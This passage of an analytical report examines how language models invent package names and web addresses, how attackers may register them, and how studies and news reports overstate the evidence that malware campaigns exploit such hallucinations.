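| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of answers that contain one. This is mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and those answers contain no packages. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both figures. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini differ so little in their share of invented mentions that the differences could be due to chance.

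Churilov concludes that these models match the best commercial models of 2024, because their rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2%. The open model, DeepSeek, is no longer far behind. But the 3.59% is for Python alone. All five newer models invented names more often than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 in Python, but less often than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript, where its rate was 4.00%. Most models in 2024 made fewer of these errors in Python than in JavaScript, whereas all five of Churilov's made more. Churilov tentatively suggests that this is because naming conventions are more varied in Python than in npm, which leaves more ways to form a plausible wrong name.

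Differences in method could explain some of this. Spracklen and colleagues rejected import statements as evidence of packages, while Churilov used them and corrected for mismatched names. The 2024 procedure also required the model to begin its reply with a package name when asked what would help with a task, so it could not reply that the task needed none.

That requirement might also explain why the studies disagree about which prompts lead to more invented names. Many Stack Overflow questions need no extra package, and a model that has to name one anyway is more likely to make it up. In 29 of the 30 tests from 2024, the Stack Overflow questions led to a higher rate of inventions than the model-written prompts. Churilov used the same prompts and found the opposite for every model, and suggested that model-written prompts stray further from the text that models learned from. This can't be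 the whole explanation, since the older models did better on those prompts.

The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented package names. Churilov also tested only models answering from memory, so the measured rates don't apply to a coding tool that looks up each package before suggesting it. Churilov notes that retrieval could eliminate invented names in agents that look up information while they work.

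### Names that several models share

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the study's 2,282 distinct invented names, which seems to fit the earlier finding that most names come from only one model. But they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363, adding up Churilov's counts). On average, each shared name appeared 26 times, and each of the others appeared fewer than two times.

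Most invented names can therefore be unique to one model while a large part of what users see comes from a short list of names that rival models share. Spracklen and colleagues' 81% counts each name once, however often a model wrote it, so it understates how much of what users see is shared across models.

The overlap between any two models was moderate. Of all the names invented by at least one model in a pair, both models invented 22% on average, with a range of 17% to 34% across pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only about 18% of their names, even though they come from the same company.

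An attacker could not have used all 104 names. Four of the JavaScript names start with a prefix that belongs to the Ember project, so nobody else can register them. In April 2026 Churilov sent an earlier, longer version of the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names on that list. PyPI's team replied that its rules allowed 41 of the Python names to be registered, but did not specify which. The earlier list had at least 109 Python names, so PyPI was already blocking more than half of them.

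### Why Churilov withdrew the earlier figures

Versions 1 to 3 of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Churilov replaced all of these figures a month later, but people still cite them. For example, a talk abstract on the programme of an October 2026 conference held by the Open Source Security Foundation gives the old range (OpenSSF, 2026).

For every model, the largest correction concerned code that was correct. The image library Pillow, for instance, is imported as PIL, so a model that writes "import PIL" is right even though the package has a different name. Churilov had treated many such module names as package names and counted them as inventions. The earlier versions also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked anything published since, and they included strings that no registry would accept as a name.

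The corrections reduced the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, 44 were impossible names, and 12 were uncertain cases or spelling variants. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model.

Churilov also could not reproduce the figure of 127 shared names from the stored data, where the old method gives 139. Of the 35 names that dropped out, 26 had appeared only in correct import statements. The broad findings held. Python was still worse than JavaScript, Haiku still had the lowest share of invented mentions, and the models still shared a substantial set of names.

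Other researchers have had similar counting problems. The first version of the detection tool in *Names Can Hurt* gave up on 79% of requests because it kept wrongly flagging names as invented packages. Among other errors, it mistook ordinary English words for package names. After the developers fixed this and added a table matching modules to packages, the figure fell to about 29%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting modules that come with Python as missing packages raised the average rate in Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. A high published rate may therefore reflect the counting method as much as the model.

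A module name that is correct in code can still be harmful in an install command, because the registry delivers whatever package has that name. Churilov therefore kept a module name on the list if any model had used it in an install command.

### Smaller models and leading questions

Churilov's low rates apply to models from large developers. The 24.7% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* is an average across eight models, including small open ones of the kind people run on their own computers. The worst case it describes is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which produced 100,896 package names, 48,330 of them invented. At least one leading open model has therefore closed the gap with commercial models that Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024, but small open models still have rates like those of 2024.

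The wording of a question can matter as much as the model. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 104,782 questions from Stack Overflow and asked four models each question in four forms. When GPT-4o-mini was asked a plain Python question, 8.36% of the packages it named were invented. When the question also asked it to recommend a package, 37.09% were. Li and Gao suggest that models tend to supply a name when asked for one, whether or not a suitable package exists.

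Their averages across all languages and forms of question range from 33% to 53% depending on the model, much higher than most other estimates. But many of the invented names would be useless to an attacker. PHP is a language used mainly for websites, and its package names have two parts, the publisher and the package. Models often gave only one part, which is the main reason Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.4% in PHP even on plain questions.

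*Names Can Hurt* reports a similar effect in a small test of Llama-3.1-8B. The tool gave up on none of the 20 data-engineering requests but on 73% of the 30 requests that the researchers wrote to provoke invented package names. These figures include real packages that looked suspicious, so they are not comparable with Churilov's. The prompts in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) combine ordinary requests for code with requests for five libraries that do a certain task, and its overall rates depend on that mixture. Rates from plain questions are a better guide to the risk for ordinary users, except where people ask a model which package to use.

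### Do people register the names?

Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had become real packages by 7 November 2026, about six months after the models produced them.

An accidental upload made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 30 April 2026, one day after sending the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov uploaded it to a public code repository. It stayed public until 7 November, and somebody else's copy is still online. Some of the names had also appeared in the first two versions of the paper. The other 2,178 invented names had never been public.

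Churilov wrote down the groups to compare and the main statistical test before checking any registry. Names that all five models invent differ from rarer ones in ways that might attract registrations even without publication, so the main comparison was with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. It was also limited to names of similar frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Across the whole data set, the shares registered were almost equal, at 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones.

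This is weak evidence that publication is safe. With groups of this size, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%. It would probably have missed a doubling or tripling. Few people may have seen the list, since Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository. PyPI's rules had also left at most 41 of the Python names open to registration, so roughly half or more of the published Python names probably couldn't be registered.

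The experiment also doesn't show whether attackers use invented names at all. Attackers who get names by querying models directly don't need a published list, so they would register published and unpublished names alike. Developers publish new packages all the time, and some will happen to choose a name that a model invented earlier, so the 1.1% could be mostly coincidence. To find out whether names are more likely to be registered because a model invented them, researchers would need a further comparison group of plausible names that no model had invented.

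### How many registrations were malicious

Churilov classified the 25 packages from their registry records, without installing any of them.

| What had happened to the name | Names |
|---|---|
| Someone published a package, contents not inspected | 22 |
| Someone published malware, which npm removed | 1 |
| Someone published an empty package or reserved the name | 2 |

At least one registration was therefore malicious, and the total would be 23 if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too. That puts the malicious share of the 2,282 invented names between 0.04% and 1.0%. The records contain no evidence favouring the upper end. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, and ordinary developers may have wanted some of them.

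The true number could exceed the top of the range. Churilov left out 21 Python names whose status at the time of the answer was uncertain. The owner of an empty package can also upload a new version with different contents at any time.

The share of invented mentions that lead to a malicious package matters more to a user than the share of invented names that do. None of the 23 possible cases is among the 104 shared names, which make up 42% of the mentions. If the 23 are typical of the remaining names, with about 1.7 mentions each, they account for between 0.03% and 0.6% of invented mentions. This range is a rough estimate of the attacker's share of errors in the worked example above, where checking became worthwhile at 0.23%. The costs in that example were made up, but even with real costs, a range this wide would not settle whether to check.

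Even the one confirmed case does not prove that the attacker was exploiting models, because the malware record shows what the package contained but not why its author chose the name. The same problem affects the named malware campaigns said to rely on invented packages. A registration also does not show that anyone installed the package on a model's advice. Registries could come closer to measuring demand for invented packages, because they receive a failed request whenever someone tries to install a package that does not exist.

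Besides the 23 possible cases above, Churilov found at least 23 other names that models suggest and that had hosted malware in the past. Thirteen are JavaScript names for which npm had replaced the malware with a placeholder before Churilov ran the models. The other ten are Python names with malware records from before 2026, whose packages have since disappeared from PyPI.

Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the registry has removed the packages. This argument is more convincing for the Python names than for the JavaScript ones, which npm now holds itself. The models may not have invented these names, since the packages once existed and their names could have been in the training text. Some may have started out as typosquats. But attackers have already used these names for malware, and a model may still suggest one to someone who asks for help.

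## Malware campaigns said to use invented package names

In October 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malware campaign on npm and said that its author had picked package names that AI models hallucinate. Headlines made the same claim about a larger campaign in August 2026. Such a claim combines four statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Models produce the name in answer to ordinary questions, without anyone steering them towards it.
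2. Someone registered the name after models had begun to produce it.
3. That person chose the name because models produce it.
4. Victims installed the package on a model's advice.

The first statement is easy to test by asking several models ordinary programming questions and checking whether they suggest the name. The questions must not steer the models, because attackers also use models to invent names. In The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025), Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, described how a criminal known as "_Iain" automated the creation of thousands of malicious packages and used ChatGPT to produce realistic variants of real names. Although a model produced those names, a developer asking for help might never see one of them.

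Testing the second statement requires two dates, because a model can also suggest a malicious package that already exists. Aboukhadijeh gave an example from January 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which answers search queries with AI-written text, suggested a malicious package that imitated the real async-mutex. The malicious package already existed, so this case resembles a planted source more than an invented name.

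The third statement is about the attacker's motive. An attacker's own notes or messages could settle it. It would also be good evidence if a campaign's package names matched names that models invent far more often than equally plausible names did. None of the public reports on the campaigns below includes either kind of evidence.

For the fourth, the companies that run the models and coding tools probably have the best records. Seth Larson, who coined "slopsquatting", told The Register that without more openness from those companies it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to quantify how many attempted installs come from hallucinations. Larson said people also try to install packages that don't exist because they mistype names, look for an internal package in the public registry, or confuse a module's name with its package's.

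No publicly known attack passes all four tests.

| Case | Models produce the name unprompted | Registration came later | Chosen for that reason | Victims came through a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomRaven, including "unused-imports" (2025–26) | Not shown | Not shown | Author gives another purpose | Asserted without evidence |
| Flooding Dropper (August 2026) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
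| "events-channel" (May 2026) | Asserted without a test | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Softjourn near miss (August 2026) | One reported instance | Unclear | Not shown | Nearly, but the engineer stopped |
| Malware under a name from Churilov's study (2026) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Lanyado's harmless "huggingface-cli" (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, but not measured |

Lanyado's demonstration is stronger evidence than any of the malware cases because Lanyado published both where the package name came from and why it was worth registering. The closest malware case is the single name that models in Churilov's study invented and somebody later registered with malware.

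### PhantomRaven

Koi Security found the campaign when its software flagged npm packages that all contacted the same suspicious domain during installation. It traced 126 packages, the first published in August 2025, with more than 86,000 downloads in total. Two days after Koi's report, Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) identified 83 more. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (2026), by Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs, described another 88 that had appeared between November 2025 and February 2026, bringing the total to almost 300.

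The packages contained only a program that prints a greeting. But each one listed a dependency at a web address outside the registry, and npm fetched a second package from there and ran its code. The original packages' npm pages showed no dependencies, and scanners that examined only the registry's copy found nothing harmful. The second package collected email addresses, details of the computer, and information about the automated systems that companies use to build and test their software.

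Koi Security attributes the names to hallucinations because they are close enough to real names that an AI "might suggest them", and plausible enough that a developer might not question them. The company does not report testing this on any model. It also says it found victims who had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but does not explain how it knew why they had installed them.

Many of the names are real plugin names with the prefix or scope missing. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and Babel, which converts newer JavaScript into older forms, each have many plugins whose full names begin the same way. A model could well shorten such a name, but people do too. Misal and Raj call the names slopsquatting, yet their description of the strategy covers any unclaimed name that a legitimate project might plausibly use. They write that, with a group of names taken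 from a family of GraphQL tools, the attacker was betting on developers typing the name without its prefix, which would be a human error.

Hallucination explains other names less well. In the second wave, two packages have the names of a well-known programmer and a design agency, and two more imitate private packages of the company Storylane. Sonatype described the first wave as imitating brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, and did not mention hallucination. One name on Sonatype's list, "some-other-config-you-use", reads like a placeholder that somebody forgot to replace in a set of instructions.

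There are also signs of dependency confusion, in which an outsider publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one. Sonatype found a package whose version jumped from 1.0.3 to 99.0.0. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains that attackers use very high numbers because npm may prefer the higher version to the company's own. A high number does little to attract a developer following a model's advice.

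Misal and Raj published their report on 10 March 2026 and added the next day that a known security researcher had allegedly made the packages. By 17 March the packages' author had told them that there was no malicious intent. The author said the data was meant to show organisations that their build systems were vulnerable, as evidence for private disclosure or for a bug bounty, which is a payment that companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws. Misal and Raj softened the wording of their report and noted that no secrets or credentials appeared to have left the affected machines, whereas Koi Security had described the campaign as actively stealing them.

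They had good reasons to treat the packages as malware. The code gathered far more data than a researcher needs to prove that a package had been installed, nothing in the packages mentioned research, and the author kept changing account names and email addresses. The author could also change what the packages did at any time without publishing a new version, and in March replaced the data-collecting code for one wave with a harmless greeting.

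Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, a database of malicious packages, said in June 2026 that he had been tracking this author since at least 2024. He said the author mainly used dependency confusion, along with some typosquatting. The author may still have taken some names from a model, but the purpose given to Misal and Raj was to test companies' build systems, which doesn't require names from a model.

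A plausible package name is weak evidence of hallucination, because attackers would create many such names without AI by altering the names of real projects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*, Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages and found that 91% used variations on a real project's name, while 9% relied on misspellings. The most common tactic, at 43.6%, was adding a suffix.

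### The "unused-imports" package

The best-known PhantomRaven name is "unused-imports". The real package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, finds code that a program imports and never uses. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, covers the false package in *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025). The entry is dated 27 October 2025 and lists a single version, 9.9.0.

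More than three months later, in early February 2026, people or machines were still downloading it 233 times a week, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido. Durnas suggests that developers may have been following AI recommendations, reinstalling software that already depended on the package, or finding the name in outdated documentation or on Stack Overflow. The article illustrates the first explanation with an imagined exchange in which Claude offers to install the package, but it does not report a test. Durnas also says that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended.

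People can get this name wrong without a model. The usage instructions on npm's *eslint-plugin-unused-imports* page shorten the plugin's name to "unused-imports" in the configuration file, and only the install command needs the full name. Someone who reads the short name in a colleague's configuration file and tries to install it will get the wrong package.

Such slips could be very rare and still account for all the downloads. The same npm page showed about 4.2 million downloads a week for the real plugin, and Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unused-imports* page gives a later figure of 7.3 million. One wrong download for every 18,000 to 31,000 right ones would produce 233 a week. The rate among people typing the command by hand would have to be higher, because many of the plugin's downloads come from automated systems that reinstall it from a saved list, with no typing involved.

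The downloads may not have done much harm by then either. npm itself now holds the name, and the server that supplied the harmful code for the first wave, which included "unused-imports", was already offline when Misal and Raj checked it for their March report.

Anyone could run the first test on this name by asking a model a few ordinary questions about cleaning up imports. A positive result would not show that the attacker got the name from a model, though. Models were probably trained on thousands of configuration files containing the short name, so a model and an attacker could easily have arrived at it separately.

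### What a download count measures

Koi Security calls the same figure of 86,000 both "downloads" and "installs", and Sonatype calls it "potential victims". These are three different quantities. A registry counts requests for a file, many of which come from security scanners, services that keep copies of the whole registry, and build servers that fetch the same packages every time they run. One company with a busy build server can therefore generate hundreds of downloads. Downloads can also undercount installs, because a company that keeps its own copy of a package may download it once and install it on many machines.

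PhantomRaven's 126 packages were downloaded 86,000 times, or about 680 times each. Researchers would need a comparison like the one Lanyado made with a second package under a nonsense name to know how many of those downloads were background traffic, and nobody has published one for PhantomRaven. Downloads can also rise after a campaign becomes public, because security companies and curious programmers fetch copies to examine.

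The author's own records may contain a better count. Misal and Raj found that the servers stored the data that each affected machine sent back and could look up entries by email address. Unlike downloads, those entries would show where the code had run. They would still include test machines on which security companies run suspicious software, and they would not show whether a person got the name from a chatbot, a colleague or an old web page.

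### Flooding Dropper

The second campaign goes by two names. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 packages in August 2026, and OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* listed 788. When a program loads one of the packages, a downloader that news reports call WEL1DROPPER fetches further malware for Windows, macOS or Linux. No researcher has claimed responsibility for this campaign, as one did for PhantomRaven.

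Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's report says only that the packages "appear to use" either slopsquatted names or randomly generated ones meant as typosquats. The Hacker News quoted both possibilities. Loupia (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, stated the first as fact in its headline: *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations").

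None of these reports describes testing a model or gives an example of a model suggesting one of the names, and nobody has publicly shown that models produce these names.

Sonatype describes an attacker who automated parts of the work, creating many accounts, publishing a few packages from each and building names by combining recurring terms with other words. The recurring terms include "bigops" and "bnpl", which usually stands for "buy now, pay later". One of the package names is "dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery". Sonatype doesn't mention hallucination, and a model is unlikely to write that name in reply to an ordinary programming question, although it could pass for an internal package at a payments company.

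That possibility has some support. The macOS version of the malware contains web addresses belonging to Russian financial companies. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which published more than 250 packages in April and May. The Hacker News describes Moika as dependency confusion. The two campaigns use the same abbreviation in server names and share a focus on mobile payments, among other similarities. These similarities don't prove a link, but they are more specific than the evidence for hallucination.

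Among more than 800 names, a few might by chance match names a model has invented. An attacker who can publish packages automatically and almost for free has little need to find out which ones.

### Researchers' packages in malware statistics

PhantomRaven is an unusually large example of a common practice. Bug-bounty researchers use dependency confusion to test whether a company's systems would install an outsider's package. If the systems install it, the package sends back a signal, which the researcher reports in the hope of payment. McCarty, speaking for OpenSourceMalware, said researchers are generally expected to collect little more than an internet address, a computer's name and a username, and never passwords.

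McCarty tried to attribute the malicious packages that entered OSV between October 2024 and January 2025, and traced between 25% and 41% of them directly or indirectly to bug-bounty researchers. Databases list the researchers' packages as malware because nobody should install them. This is one person's estimate, but even at the lower figure, a count of malicious packages considerably overstates the number published by criminals.

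The disputed packages remain in the statistics. OSV's *MAL-2026-1504* (2026), a record for one package from PhantomRaven's second wave, describes the code as collecting access tokens from companies' build systems, although Misal and Raj concluded that no secrets appeared to have been taken. Someone who counted such records as attacks, and shortened plugin names as hallucinations, could arrive at hundreds of slopsquatting attacks, none of them confirmed.

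This also weakens the closest case, in which malware was registered under a name from Churilov's study, because the malware record could describe a researcher's package.

However, a research label does not make a package safe. Sonatype's *Exploit creator selling 250 reserved npm packages via Telegram* describes packages that carried the note "bugbounty test. dont worry. be happy" while their author was offering them for sale with working attack code. Moika is similarly ambiguous, since some of its packages were labeled as security research and others stole credentials.

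### Later cases

In the same June 2026 discussion, OpenSourceMalware gave the package "events-channel" as an example of a hallucinated name that an attacker had turned into malware. McCarty said he had seen it in home-made MCP servers, programs that connect AI agents to outside tools. If models wrote those programs, the name may have come from them. But he also called the package a typosquat, pointed out that an older package has almost the same name, and did not describe testing whether a model would suggest it. ShieldedStack's *Top 10 malicious compromised packages* (2026) treats it as an imitation of "events", a module included with Node.js, which runs JavaScript.

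The download counts don't help decide between these explanations. ShieldedStack listed 39,778 downloads in a list dated 31 May, and OpenSourceMalware reported a total of 168,000 on 4 June. The two figures may cover different periods, but if they are comparable, the count quadrupled in four days, which suggests automated traffic more than thousands of developers asking the same question.

A case from August 2026 comes closer to meeting the fourth test, although the attack failed. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells a report from The Register that an AI coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. Softjourn requires its staff to check every package that an AI suggests. The engineer looked up the source code, found a project only a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it.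 The same check might have missed "events-channel", whose publisher, according to ShieldedStack, had forged a project history going back to 2011.

Churchill says that the agent invented the name and that an attacker had already registered it. The project's age makes it unlikely that the model had learned about the package in training. But many coding agents can search the web, and if this one found the package that way, the attacker didn't need to predict an invented name. The agent's search record could show whether it did. Churchill's account does not include that record or name the package, so other researchers can't ask other models the same question or compare the dates.

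## Invented web addresses and phishing

Models invent web addresses as well as package names, which could harm anyone who asks a chatbot where to log in. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. It used plain questions, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark and wanted the official site. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models named 97 different domains over several rounds. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or without active content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. An attacker could have registered at most 28 of the 97, and probably fewer, because a parked domain already has an owner even though it shows only a placeholder page.

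Of the 97 domains, 33 (34%) did not belong to the brand. Press accounts often apply this percentage to a different total. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* applies it to the 131 hostnames that the models gave, and ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) applies it to 131 URLs. A hostname is the full name of a server, such as login.example.com, and one domain can have many hostnames. The confusion started with Netcraft, whose article opens by applying the 34% to hostnames but gives a breakdown only for domains.

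Netcraft's count doesn't support its further conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own, because it included each domain once, however often the models named it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about one bank, giving the right domain 97 times and three different wrong ones once each. Three quarters of the distinct domains would be wrong, but only 3% of the answers would be. In a small check counted by brand, *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge suspicious domain names, asked five open models twice for the official domains of 64 brands. Each model got between 54 and 61 right. The models and brands differ from Netcraft's, so this doesn't correct the 34%, but it suggests that models know the main address of most big brands. Every model gave the same answers both times, including the wrong ones.

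Netcraft found that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, but it gives no figures. The pattern would fit the finding that models invent more about subjects that are rare in their training text.

In Netcraft's best-known example, the AI search engine Perplexity answered a question about logging in to the American bank Wells Fargo with a link to a phishing page, placed above the real site. Perplexity did not invent the address. The page already existed, so its owner did not have to predict what a model would make up.

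### Paths, subdomains and whole domains

Whether an outsider can claim an invented address depends on which part the model invented. In the address login.example.com/account, "example.com" is the domain, "login" is a subdomain and "/account" is a path, which points to one page. Only whoever controls example.com can create a new path or subdomain there, so an outsider can normally claim an invented address only if the whole domain is made up. However, some companies let customers create pages under the company's domain, and an outsider may be able to claim a path or subdomain there. Google Sites, which hosted the false Wells Fargo page, works this way.

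Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the largest survey of invented addresses, *Phantom Squatting*, in June 2026. Its software wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and sent them to two small, cheap models, released in April and June 2025, at three temperature settings. The team collected 2.1 million distinct addresses and ignored replies that contained none. Its percentages, like Netcraft's, are therefore shares of distinct addresses and do not measure how often a user would get a bad one.

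About 37% of the addresses (809,455) did not resolve, meaning they led to no working server. Unit 42 classed 49.7% of these as invented paths, 39.5% as invented subdomains and 10.8%, or about 87,630, as wholly invented domains. It also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy, which is hard to reconcile with the 87,630. Many addresses in the subdomain group were probably subdomains of unregistered domains. In one of Unit 42's cases, the models wrote an "admin" subdomain of a domain that nobody owned. The path group is also puzzling, because Unit 42 describes testing addresses with the internet's name lookup system, which ignores paths, so a missing page on a working site should have passed. The three-way split is therefore only a rough guide to how many of the invented addresses an outsider could claim.

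A model that invents fewer addresses can still create more openings for attackers. In Unit 42's data, 44.6% of the April model's addresses did not resolve, compared with 27.5% of the June model's. But the whole domain was invented in 20% of the June model's failures, compared with only about 6% of the April model's, a figure calculated from Unit 42's totals. Wholly invented domains therefore made up roughly 5.5% of all the addresses the June model wrote, compared with roughly 3% for the April model.

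Randomness explains little of why models invent addresses. The share of non-existent addresses was 43% at the highest temperature, but it was still 35% at the lowest, slightly above the 33% at the middle setting. As with package names, many invented addresses seem to be the model's most likely answer.

Unit 42 also found that security databases had flagged 13,229 of the addresses (0.61%) as malicious, about two thirds of them for malware and 16% for phishing. It describes these addresses as hallucinated, but they existed when the researchers checked them, and a model could have learned such an address from its training text, for example if criminals later broke into a legitimate site. Large collections of web addresses also tend to include a few malicious ones. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found malicious labels on 439 of 125,555 domains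 that search engines returned (about 0.35%). The two percentages measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the 0.61% may not reflect a special weakness of models.

### Registrations that followed a prediction

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and monitored new registrations. It says it predicted malicious registrations 18 to 51 days ahead. The article describes six cases, but not the one with 18 days' notice.

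| Target | Time from prediction to registration | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Phishing site that collected card and bank details |
| Customers of a national postal service | 51 days | Imitation site offering a malicious Android app |
| Customers of a sports betting company | 45 days | Imitation site aimed at Bangladesh |
| Customers of a competing betting company | 40 days | Similar site, registered by the same person or group within 18 minutes |
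| A regional European bank | 35 days | Somebody registered a lapsed domain again |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the prediction | Site that collected companies' login details |

In the marketplace case, both models had produced the domain on 8 March 2026, at all three temperature settings. An attacker registered it on 31 March and put up a phishing kit called Montana Empire, which copied the real shop and let an operator approve victims' one-time passwords by hand. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

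### Did the attackers get the names from models?

Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively weaponizing" the web addresses that models invent. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, repeats this as fact. By the four tests applied to the malware campaigns above, Unit 42 has good evidence that several registrations came after a model had produced the name. It has not shown that models give these names in reply to ordinary questions, that attackers chose the names because models do so, or that any victim reached the sites through a model.

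The first difficulty is that Unit 42 designed its prompts to draw out invented addresses. They exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept the premise of a question. The published examples from the marketplace case are about a payment test system, an administrative dashboard and a billing portal. A question that assumes such a portal exists encourages the model to supply an address for it, much as asking for a package recommendation increases invented package names. The phishing site targeted shoppers, who would have little reason to ask about a test system or an administrator's dashboard. Unit 42 doesn't report whether a plain login question would have produced the same domain.

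Unit 42 infers that the marketplace attacker and its own researchers both found the domain through a model's prediction. Its most suggestive evidence is that the attacker used an AI coding assistant. The phishing kit contained the assistant's project folder, and session logs showed the attacker using the assistant to copy the real shop, write the server's code and build controls that ran through the messaging service Telegram. But the logs, as Unit 42 describes them, are about writing software. Direct evidence would be a request for a domain name in those logs, which Unit 42 does not report.

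Some matches would also occur by chance. The watch list had about 250,000 names, or roughly 270 for each brand, and criminals constantly register names that resemble well-known brands. Five of the six cases were registrations that followed a prediction. If criminals registered one in every 50,000 plausible brand names over the same period, a list of that size would produce about five matches even if no attacker had used a model. As with the registered package names in Churilov's study, only a comparison with equally plausible names that no model produced could rule out chance, and Unit 42 reports no such comparison. It also doesn't say how many names on the watch list were registered in total, or how many of those registrations were harmless.

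The Emirati bank's case most clearly suggests another explanation, that attackers and models can arrive at the same name independently. The attacker registered that domain on 1 April 2025, and Unit 42's models produced it 11 months later. The attacker could have consulted an earlier model, but the name was easy to think of without one. Several of the domains in these cases join a brand to a common word such as "login" or "business". Security specialists call this combosquatting, and *ClaimMirage* cites a long-term study of it from 2017, well before chatbots became popular. Companies name their real sites in much the same way, so models learn the pattern, and scammers copy it because customers find it believable. Unit 42 itself says that models and human attackers "independently converged" in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that attackers are exploiting the models.

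Unit 42 argues that the models must have invented the domains because both models came out before anyone registered them. This is wrong for the Emirati domain, which was registered two months before the second model came out. That domain may still have been missing from both models' training text, because developers usually stop collecting text some months before a release. Someone had owned the European bank's domain before, so the models may have reproduced an old address from their training text instead of inventing one.

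This evidence doesn't rule out that attackers collect invented domains. Buying one is cheap, and a phisher who took a name from a model would leave much the same public traces as one who thought of it unaided. The cases support only the conclusion that small models can produce some of the names that phishers later use.

### Prediction as a warning

That is useful to defenders even if no attacker consults a model. Many filters block sites based on their history, and a newly registered domain has none. A watch list lets a security team examine a suspicious domain as soon as it appears, before anyone has reported it. Unit 42 detected the fake marketplace on the day its domain was registered and the fake postal app within hours. There is no site to block until somebody buys the domain, so the number of days between prediction and registration matters less than it seems, although the brand could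 use that time to buy the domain first.

Netcraft considers it impractical for brands to register every invented domain, since models will always produce new variations. At an assumed $10 a year per domain, registering Unit 42's 270 or so names per brand would cost about $2,700 a year, which a large bank could easily afford, but a different model or set of prompts would produce a different list. Unit 42 therefore gives priority to domains that both models produce and to those that appear even at the lowest temperature. Ordinary users are also most likely to see these names, if the models offer them in reply to ordinary questions at all.

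It is unclear whether a model makes a better watch list than simpler methods. A short program could join each brand's name to the words phishers use most often. If that list caught as many malicious registrations per thousand names watched as the model's list, the 685,339 prompts would have added nothing. Neither Unit 42 nor Netcraft has published this comparison, and both have a commercial interest in the result because they sell protection against malicious sites.

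### Assistants that search the web

The models in Netcraft's 2025 test answered from memory. An assistant that searches can copy an address from its results, which should make invented addresses rarer but does not eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten search-backed models and research agents cited as sources. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses had probably never existed. The highest rate came from a Google research agent that cited an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's research agent also cited many sources, but only 3.5% of its addresses appeared to be invented.

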